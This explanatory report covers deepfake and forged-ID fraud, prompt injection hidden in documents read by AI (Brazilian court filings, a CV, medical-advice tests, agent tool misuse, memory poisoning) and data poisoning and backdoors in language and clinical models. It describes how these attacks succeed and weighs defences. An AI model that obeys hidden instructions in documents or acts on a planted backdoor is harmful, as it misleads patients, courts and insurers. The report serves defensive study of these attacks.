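Separate software can look for morphs. Single-image detectors search only the suspect photograph for traces left by morphing software. Differential detectors compare it with a second photograph that officials know to be genuine, such as one from a border gate. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, at a false alarm rate of 1%, but well below 40% of those from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across different kinds of morphing software.

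Developers can't tell from a deep network's weights whether it has learned to detect blended faces in general or only the traces left by a few programs. They have to test it on forgeries made with tools that weren't used for its training data, as NIST does by keeping some of its test data secret. Buyers should ask for the same kind of test for generated faces, cloned voices and forged documents, because a supplier's own test examples probably resemble those used in training.

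Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when morphs are rare. One leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. If one passport application in 10,000 contained a morph, the detector would flag about 72 morphs and 10,000 genuine photographs in every million applications. Ngan and Grother acknowledge that nobody knows the true proportion. They suggest that an office set its threshold so that staff can investigate every alarm. Ngan has also proposed running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases later, which would help show how common morphs are without delaying travellers.

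### Confirmed cases and losses

Much of the talk of surging deepfake fraud comes from companies that sell protection against it. Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud*, repeat several vendors' growth rates, but a percentage rise with no starting count can't show how common the fraud is. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports a warning about injected selfies from UK Finance, the bank trade body, alongside losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, but that total covers all payment fraud and doesn't show how much involved deepfakes. Police and court records are a better guide to the methods people use, though not to how often they use them.

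In some of these cases, forged faces passed automated checks. In October 2025 Ukrainian police described a group that had opened accounts or signed contracts in the names of at least 286 people. According to Головне в Україні's *DeepFake-кредити*, the group's organiser put victims' faces over her own in short videos. The videos passed banks' automatic checks, and the group took out loans worth over 4 million hryvnias (a little under $100,000). The group already had the victims' banking passwords, phone numbers and authorisation codes, and had used them to download the victims' official digital documents.

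A person also watched the video calls in a Spanish case. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports the arrest of a man accused of using live face-swapping software and forged identity cards on calls with a company that issues digital signatures. He allegedly made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people. The company had reported a series of suspicious requests, and the software failed briefly during a call and exposed his face. Police haven't disclosed how many attempts succeeded, so we can't tell from this case how well the check worked.

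Forged documents are available in bulk. In February 2026 the operator of a website called OnlyFake pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 digital images of false passports, licences and other documents, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty To Selling More Than 10,000* adds that the site offered packages of up to 1,000 and that the images let people get around identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Two years earlier, journalists had used one of the site's images to pass the identity check at the exchange OKX, as 404 Media's *Inside the underground site where AI neural networks churns out fake IDs* describes.

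Fraudsters took the largest sums by deceiving employees, without having to beat a biometric system. US prosecutors allege that three men and their associates stole about $129 million by imitating chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls with staff who could approve payments. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* lists two hospital systems among the victims, with losses of $4.83 million and $2.97 million. Fideuram, an Italian private bank, lost €95 million after its chair believed a message and then a call in a lawyer's cloned voice, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. Authorities have recovered about €53 million.

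In healthcare, the confirmed cases mostly involve written records. Four men in Minnesota pleaded guilty in July 2026 to taking about $2.2 million from Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, for housing help they never provided or had exaggerated. When insurers asked for evidence, the men made up records with ChatGPT, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*. Two others took about $3.5 million from the same programme and also used ChatGPT to write client notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*. In both schemes, ChatGPT made requests for supporting documents much easier to satisfy.

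Older methods, such as forging signatures, still work. In a case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), an office manager allegedly forged four clinicians' signatures on orders for laboratory tests. The laboratory billed Medicare about $9.1 million and received about $2.1 million, although some of the patients were already dead.

For public benefits, the best evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which invented people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal marketplace approved all four fake applicants for 2024 and nearly all of those for 2025. Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025) reports that 18 of the 20 applicants for 2025 were still covered that September. GAO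 acknowledges that the sample is too small to estimate the amount of fraud in the programme. But the 2024 applicants first failed an identity check, then won approval by sending in false documents. GAO got similar results between 2014 and 2016, well before people could generate convincing fake passports in minutes.

### Which defences help

A fallback needs to be at least as hard to fool as the check it replaces. Honest people need one because any system will refuse some of them, but in the GAO tests the fallback was easier to get through. If the agency in the worked example sent all 20,930 refused applicants to an office with their original documents, only about 2% of all applicants would have to travel, and the 19,980 genuine applicants among those refused could still get what they were owed. Forgers would have to show their own faces to an official. The office has to be easy to reach,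 or false refusals will do the most harm to people who can't travel.

Passport offices can apply the same idea earlier by having staff take the photograph. Ngan and Grother regard keeping morphs out at this stage as one of the most effective defences. Applicants travel less if they can use certified photographers or secure photo booths that send pictures straight to the agency, but an unattended booth still needs protection against someone holding a screen up to the camera. For renewals, an office can also search its existing photographs. A morph should match the applicant's earlier pictures less closely than a genuine photograph would, and it may also match another person's.

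A document with a chip is much harder to forge than a printed card. The issuing state signs the chip's contents with a secret key, so a reader can detect any change to the name or photograph. A generated picture of a passport has no chip to read. But the signature proves only what the state issued, so a passport issued with a morphed photograph still passes. Fingerprints in the chip can help catch this, because officials usually collect them in person.

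Bank cards suggest how much chips might reduce fraud and where it would move. Amador Medina and colleagues cite Visa's figure that counterfeit fraud fell by 76% within three years at US shops that accepted chips. Visa has an interest in that figure, and the researchers note that some of the fraud moved to online payments, which don't use the chip. US health insurance cards have no chip. An agency that required people to read a chip with a phone would exclude some of the 9% of American adults who don't own a smartphone.

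Limits on retries have to count more than the attempts made under each identity. The Spanish suspect's 38 alleged attempts used over 30 identities, so at least 31 of them were the first under a new identity, and a limit for each identity would have stopped few of them. Police linked more than 320 phone lines to 24 devices, which suggests counting attempts by device as well. Organisations can also make each attempt more expensive. If the $1.2 million covers all of OnlyFake's sales, its customers paid at most about $120 a document. At that price, a fraudster who needed a new document for every attempt would spend an average of about $870 per success if checks missed 13.8% of forgeries, and $2,400 if they missed 5%.

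Stopping injected video requires a separate defence, such as an app that checks whether the picture is coming from the phone's real camera. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that this could have protected the Spanish company. That is plausible, but the test results for liveness checks give reason to doubt that every such product works. Using several detectors together may help. In a NIST test of software for spotting fake faces, a combination of four leading algorithms beat any one of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*.

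For payments and claims, a check through a second channel can work even when the forgery is perfect, if the organisation chooses the channel. In the $129 million case, fraudsters supplied a false confirmation by posing as real lawyers from well-known firms. One New York bank avoided losing $2.85 million because its back office stopped a transfer that an employee had already authorised. A code sent to a customer's phone would have done little to stop the Ukrainian group, which already controlled its victims' accounts and codes. A safer method is to call a number that was on file long before the request, and to treat any recent change of number as suspicious.

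Insurers can check claims by asking patients, as well as the provider, whether a service took place. The Minnesota defendants could invent notes for 350 people, but could not easily control what each of them would tell an investigator. The insurer has to phone patients itself, because recordings of their answers can be faked. According to CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, defendants in a $703 million scheme that prosecutors charged in June 2025 allegedly used AI to make recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products.

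## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in documents

Someone who forges a document has to make its false facts believable to a human reader, but if a language model reads it, the forger can also try prompt injection, which means adding orders for the model. Security researchers call this indirect when the orders are in material that the model processes for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text ordering the software to approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply even though the recruiter asked only for a score.

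### Why a model can follow text it should only process

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a reply, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(tₖ | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ₋₁)

Suppose a benefits agency gives a model 200 tokens of instructions followed by a claimant's 1,000-token letter. The model receives both as a single sequence of 1,200 tokens. The agency can mark where the letter begins, but the marker is also just tokens in the sequence. Training can make the model more likely to follow the agency's text than the claimant's, but it can't stop the letter from affecting the reply, because the model couldn't summarise a letter that had no effect on it.

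Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an online form and the database runs it. Web developers fixed SQL injection by sending commands separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed.

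Whether the model should act on a request in a document depends on the writer's authority to make it, not on the wording. A referral letter, for example, may properly ask for an urgent scan. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the authority to decide what the page says, but not what a visitor's software does next.

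Outsiders' text enters these systems in many places.

| Material | Who can write in it | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letters and clinical notes | Clinics, staff, other record systems | Faster treatment, approval of a procedure |
| Scans and photographed documents | Anyone who handles the image | A different reading |
| Insurance claims | Care providers, policyholders | Payment |
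| Benefit applications | Claimants and their advisers | An award |
| Web pages and retrieved papers | Anyone who can publish | Sales of a drug, or public distrust |

Someone who puts instructions in a document can hide them from human readers. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, images, invisible characters and metadata (information stored with a file) as ways to do this. But the instructions don't have to be hidden if nobody reads the whole document.

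### Tests on medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested how models respond to such text. The team, which included researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for help and an attacker tries to make it recommend something unsuitable. The recommendations ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects.

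The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without injected text, for a total of 216 dialogues. In the injected dialogues, a program added instructions to the patient's message asking for treatment. For the milder harms the instructions used the patient's own details, and for the most dangerous ones they cited invented studies and guidelines.

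| Model | Unsafe advice after injection | Still present at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without injected text, the models gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108 dialogues. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, while the other two models recommended it every time. The follow-up figures for opioids are less clear, because the models repeated mildly inappropriate advice in 18 of 36 dialogues after an attack and in 10 of 36 without one.

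In October 2025 the team tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None of the three recommended it without the injection. Five runs are very few, since a model that recommends the drug 55% of the time would do so in all five runs in about one of every 20 such tests. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the percentages describe products of 2024 and 2025.

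The study also assumed that the attacker could rewrite the patient's messages. In the later test, the attacker did this through malicious code in the patient's browser. Someone with that much control could change the answer on the patient's screen without fooling the model. The results are good evidence that these models followed false medical instructions when they received them, but much weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could deliver those instructions.

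An outsider can plant instructions more easily in a letter or a retrieved paper than in the user's question, but they may affect the model differently there. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared the two routes on 13 older open models, using a benchmark of 9,697 medical items. When the injected text was in a retrieved document instead of the user's question, more of the unsafe answers were moderately harmful and fewer were severely harmful. Defences that reduced the number of unsafe answers did not always reduce the number of severe ones, so a tester should count the severe ones separately. The benchmark gave the model a poisoned document every time, so it did not measure how often a search would find one.

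### False advice that contains no command

A manipulator may not need to give an order at all. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published a study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026 on false claims in medical text. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), they took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one invented recommendation into each. One patient, who was bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, supposedly had advice to drink cold milk. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models and also used invented cases and social media posts. (HLTH gives lower counts, of nine models and just over a million prompts.)

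Reuters' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that errors in realistic discharge notes misled the tested models more easily than errors in social media conversations. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The study measured how readily the models accepted false information, not how well they resisted an attacker. It still matters for defence, because a filter that searches for commands would not catch a false medical claim that contains none.

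Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested both kinds of text on newer models. They took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one passage to each patient record that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of their eight attacks used instructions and six used persuasion. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the system's answer from the correct one to the attacker's.

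In the same study, having several AI agents discuss a case mostly didn't help. Attacks on a single copy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded in 28.7% of cases, against 26.8% for MDAgents, a system that assigns harder cases to a team. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded more often against the team system (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Every agent reads the same record, so the injected passage can mislead most of them at once. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack, and in almost two thirds with one. Buyers shouldn't treat agreement between agents as independent confirmation if they all read the same documents.

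### Hidden commands in court filings

Prompt injection still tops the list of language model risks kept by OWASP, a software security non-profit, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports few incidents. Courts have documented some of the clearest cases in government casework.

In Brazil, courts use AI to summarise cases and organise documents. Folhapress' *Comitê do CNJ aprova protocolo para barrar manipulação de decisões judiciais* (2026) describes a petition that had invisible text at the top, filed in a labour court in the state of Pará. The text instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially, so it was probably aimed at the other side's software. The court's system detected the text, raised an alert and stopped processing the file. The judge fined the lawyers responsible 84,000 reais, and the state bar suspended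 them for 30 days. Filings in São Paulo and Campinas contained hidden instructions to grant free legal aid and urgent relief.

*A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports hidden commands in two cases against banks. In one of them, the bank's lawyers found the text. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted in September 2026 to fine a lawyer who had admitted using the tactic. The lawyer said he had acted out of anguish.

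Brazil's Superior Court of Justice scanned nearly 6 million filings for hidden commands, according to Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026). The scan flagged 116 filings, and staff confirmed hidden commands in 40, or about one in 150,000. This rate is a minimum, since a scan can find only the kinds of hiding it looks for. The court had said in May that its AI system neutralised the attempts, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026), but the court was judging its own software.

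In Connecticut, a man representing himself against a weight-loss surgery company used white text in a court filing to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him. The man lost his right to file electronically, Smith reports, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, a person found the text without a security tool, after noticing something odd about the document.

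Insurance claims and benefit applications, like court filings, are written by people with a stake in the outcome and read by an official's software. A court filing also has an opponent who reads it and looks for tricks, but most claims don't, so the insurer or agency has to check for hidden instructions itself. One way is to turn each page into an image, extract the visible words, and compare them with the text stored in the file. Staff would have to check the differences, because scanned documents often have a harmless invisible text layer that makes them searchable. The comparison can't detect false advice in the visible text.

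### What changes when the model can act

A model that only writes summaries can mislead its readers, but an agent can also alter records, send messages or make payments. David C advises developers to assume the worst about what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Suppose an insurer's agent can open any member's record and send emails. A hidden instruction in one person's claim might make the agent email another member's record to an outsider, even though the claimant has no access to the insurer's computers. The attack fails if the agent can open only the claimant's own record or can't send email. Researchers demonstrated a real flaw of this sort, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened the email. According to Smith, the product no longer has the flaw.

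Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker who plants a false fact in those notes may influence a decision weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated this. Unlike false text planted in training data, the attack does not change the model's weights, so an organisation can undo it by finding and deleting the note.

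Hospitals can't limit the permissions of AI agents they don't know about, and they may not know about all the agents they have. *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said people were deploying AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. The survey appeared on the website of Imprivata, a company that sells access controls, and it doesn't show how many of those tools can do anything dangerous.

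### Training, filters and marked text

The weakest defences are meant to stop the model from following injected text. Developers can train the model to ignore commands in documents, warn it in its instructions, put markers around text from outsiders, or run a detector for injected text first. Sakib and colleagues compared several of these defences on the MDAgents system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen | Attacks that succeeded, Llama | Accuracy without attack, Llama |
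|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspect text | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

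Markers made no useful difference against the attacks by Sakib and colleagues, most of which contained no command for the model to disregard. This is why the result is compatible with the Microsoft research David C cites, in which marking did make injection harder. One of the attacks used a fake note in which a team of specialists had agreed on the attacker's answer. It succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the existing defence that worked best on it.

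Warnings have worked better against open requests for something unsafe. In another study led by Mount Sinai, brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. When the researchers repeated a case ten times, about a fifth of the sets of ten answers included more than one type. A tester who runs each case once can therefore pass a model that would fail on the next attempt.

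Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and one small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The new attacks worked on up to 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on up to 11 against the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks.

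They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. After this, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text over around 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how many different techniques it tested and how many tries the attacker had, since the total number of attacks means little.

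A buyer should also ask how much legitimate work the system completes during an attack. In one test from the same research, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the new training did, but it threw out whole documents, and the agent finished only about 16% of its users' tasks. At a benefits agency, a hidden sentence in a genuine letter could therefore delay someone's payment. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

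The last defence in the table works differently, because it doesn't look for an attack.

1. A model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
2. A model looks for judgements that support the system's first decision. If there are none, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, a model checks every judgement against the findings alone, without knowing what the system decided.
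4. Software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

Sakib and colleagues chose this method because the models could often recognise the bad advice when they considered it separately. When asked to check a passage they had just followed, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. The method also remained effective against attackers who knew about it. It was less effective for free-text recommendations, where the share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%.

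Even a 4% success rate is too high for some uses. A fraud group that submitted 100 independent claims at that rate would have a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The method also depends on the findings being true. A hospital that invents a test result to support its claim is committing ordinary record fraud, which the insurer can detect only with evidence from another source.

### Separating reading from acting

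A stronger approach is to assume that injected text will sometimes manipulate the model and to limit the harm it can do. An insurer could have one model read a hospital's letter and fill in a form with four fields: procedure code, date, amount and provider number. Ordinary software would reject anything that didn't fit, and the payment program would receive only the form. An instruction to email a patient's record would not fit any of the fields, so it would not reach the payment program. Injected text could still make the model enter the wrong amount, so the insurer would have to check it against an independent record.

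CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this idea to more varied tasks. It plans its steps from the user's request, which is treated as trusted. Text from documents can supply values for those steps but can't add new ones, and the software also tracks where each value may be sent. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed most tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with provable security, but was somewhat less useful than an unrestricted agent. The proof covers only what the agent does with data, so it can't guarantee that a summary of a misleading letter is true.

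### Giving the agent fewer powers

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. David C recommends a simple version for language models, in which a model has no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a claimant's letter could then add a document to the claimant's file, but could not open other files or approve a payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' letter scanner is already close to this because it only labels and lists letters.

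Kearns measured the effect on an application that writes medical reports. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data and used the same conversation for every request, so text injected into one user's request could make the agent retrieve another patient's report. The new design split the work among several agents. The agent that assigned the tasks never received patient data, and each agent had a list of permitted tools, with software blocking all others. The program also assembled the model's instructions on its server, where users could not edit them. Kearns tried 40 attacks on both designs with each of five small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 200 trials per design.

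| What the attacker wanted | Trials per design | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a field in the patient's record | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved X-ray records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

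The tool-misuse row shows why the limits should be outside the model. The new design stopped seven attacks that had worked before. In six of them, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool, but the permission list blocked it. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so the extra security did not make the application worse at its job. However, zero successful attacks in only 25 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. Kearns also changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

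The first row is the most important for high-risk decisions. An agent that writes diagnoses must be able to write a diagnosis, so removing its other powers doesn't stop text in the record from changing what it writes. The same applies to an agent that recommends whether to pay a claim, because the recommendation is what a claimant who wants approval is trying to influence. Kearns concludes that clinical results need a check that doesn't depend on the language model. For a claim, this could be a fixed rule that uses payroll records, or a laboratory result that the insurer gets directly from the laboratory.

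### Requiring a person's approval

An organisation can require a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment, a prescription or a message to an outsider. Ordinary software should determine which steps need approval, because injected text might cause a model to classify a step as routine. The person should see the exact action and the original document, because the injected text may also have shaped the model's summary. Even with this information, reviewers may not notice bad advice.

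Folhapress reports that a committee of Brazil's National Justice Council approved guidance in May 2026 under which staff would check documents before any AI reads them. Brazil has about 75 million court cases, and even one minute on each would take 1.25 million hours. Courts could reduce the work by using software to compare each document's visible and stored text, and sending staff only the mismatches. The committee also wants courts to keep the fraudulent files as evidence and to stop AI tools from writing phrases that sound like rulings, such as "I grant the request". That last measure leaves the decision to the judge, but a misleading summary could still influence the judge.

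The NCSC's advice allows for some injected text getting past these safeguards. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable. An insurer could probably accept that risk in software that sorts incoming letters, where a mistake means a delay. The risk would be much harder to justify for an agent that pays large claims based on the claimant's own documents, with no independent record to check them against.

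## Checking training data and supplied models for planted faults

An instruction hidden in a document affects a language model only while the model is processing that document. Data poisoning lasts longer because the developer trains the model on the planted examples, which changes its weights. Some poisoned examples teach a model false facts. Others create a backdoor that an odd phrase in a note or a small mark on a scan could trigger.

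With n ordinary examples and m poisoned ones, the average loss that training tries to lower is

(1/(n + m)) × [total loss on the n ordinary examples + total loss on the m poisoned ones]

Because the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, the network can reduce its total error on them by learning to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. This need not increase its total error on the clean examples, so accuracy on ordinary cases, the figure a buyer sees, hardly changes.

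### How a buyer inherits the fault

A hospital or agency that has never trained a model still depends on data that other people chose. The Department for Work and Pensions' letter scanner, for example, runs on weights that Facebook's laboratory trained. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that researchers share large models because training them takes so much computing power, and that clinical teams then adapt these models to tasks such as summarising notes. One poisoned model could therefore affect many products.

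An attacker who can alter the finished model can plant faults without touching the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Anyone who handles the model file between the developer and the hospital could in principle make such a change.

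### Medical falsehoods in web text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

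Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, and that this led to 4.8% more harmful content. That rise is modest, and the headline's claim that the whole model becomes compromised is a large overstatement. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of questions would now give them to about 10.5%. That could still hurt many people if millions used the model. To detect the difference reliably, a tester would have to grade about 60,000 answers from the poisoned model and as many from a clean copy, which a buyer rarely has.

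Alber and colleagues' defence checks the answers and leaves the model alone. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software compares the medical claims in each answer with the graph and flags the ones that don't fit. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision P, the share of its flags that are correct:

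F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving this for P gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, says the check ran in near-real time and is fast enough for routine use.

A check of this kind can catch a false claim whether it came from poisoning or an honest mistake. But it covers only relationships in the graph, and it can't judge a bare number such as a risk score. Developers often build these graphs from published papers, which may also be open to attack. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether text from a language model could corrupt these graphs.

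### Why 250 documents can be enough

Alber and colleagues expressed the poison as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters more. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

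The table shows how different this looks as a count and as a percentage. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success required the same percentage as in the smallest model.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed if the share mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 830 |
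| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

Souly and colleagues found that training bigger models on more clean text did not protect them from poisoning, even though the poisoned text made up a smaller share of the data. They saw the same pattern when they adapted existing models to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

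The figure of 250 can also be misleading, because it counts only documents that reach the training data, and most planted text never does. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many false comments on web pages would get through. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the developers' filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Text planted in online adverts didn't get through, because it was missing from the extracted text.

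*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with its size and with how far its training has progressed, so 250 is not a universal constant either. Souly and colleagues also chose an unusually simple fault, in which the model writes nonsense after a trigger. This could disrupt a service, which might interest a hostile state, but it would not approve a false claim or recommend the wrong drug. Anyone who saw the output would know something was wrong. Their figure of 250 and Alber and colleagues' 2,000 articles therefore measure different things and are not interchangeable.

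*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planted fault survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The fault was also more dangerous, because when a trigger was present, the agent could run a command of the attacker's choosing. The researchers trained three models of different sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for the largest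 model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

That attack needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate a poisoning rate of 0.0005% with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for a matching model at the full 0.1% rate. A backdoor that makes an agent do something useful to an attacker seems to need many more poisoned documents than one that produces nonsense. The lists of permitted actions that limit prompt injection also help against this kind of backdoor.

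### Backdoors in clinical prediction models

Models that predict outcomes from patients' records have much smaller training sets, so an attacker needs to poison fewer examples. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked four models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The trigger was a pattern of blank fields, which looks normal because over half the fields in such records are blank anyway. With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest model, a linear one. An earlier method had needed to poison 3%. On ordinary records, the four models' performance fell by an average of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

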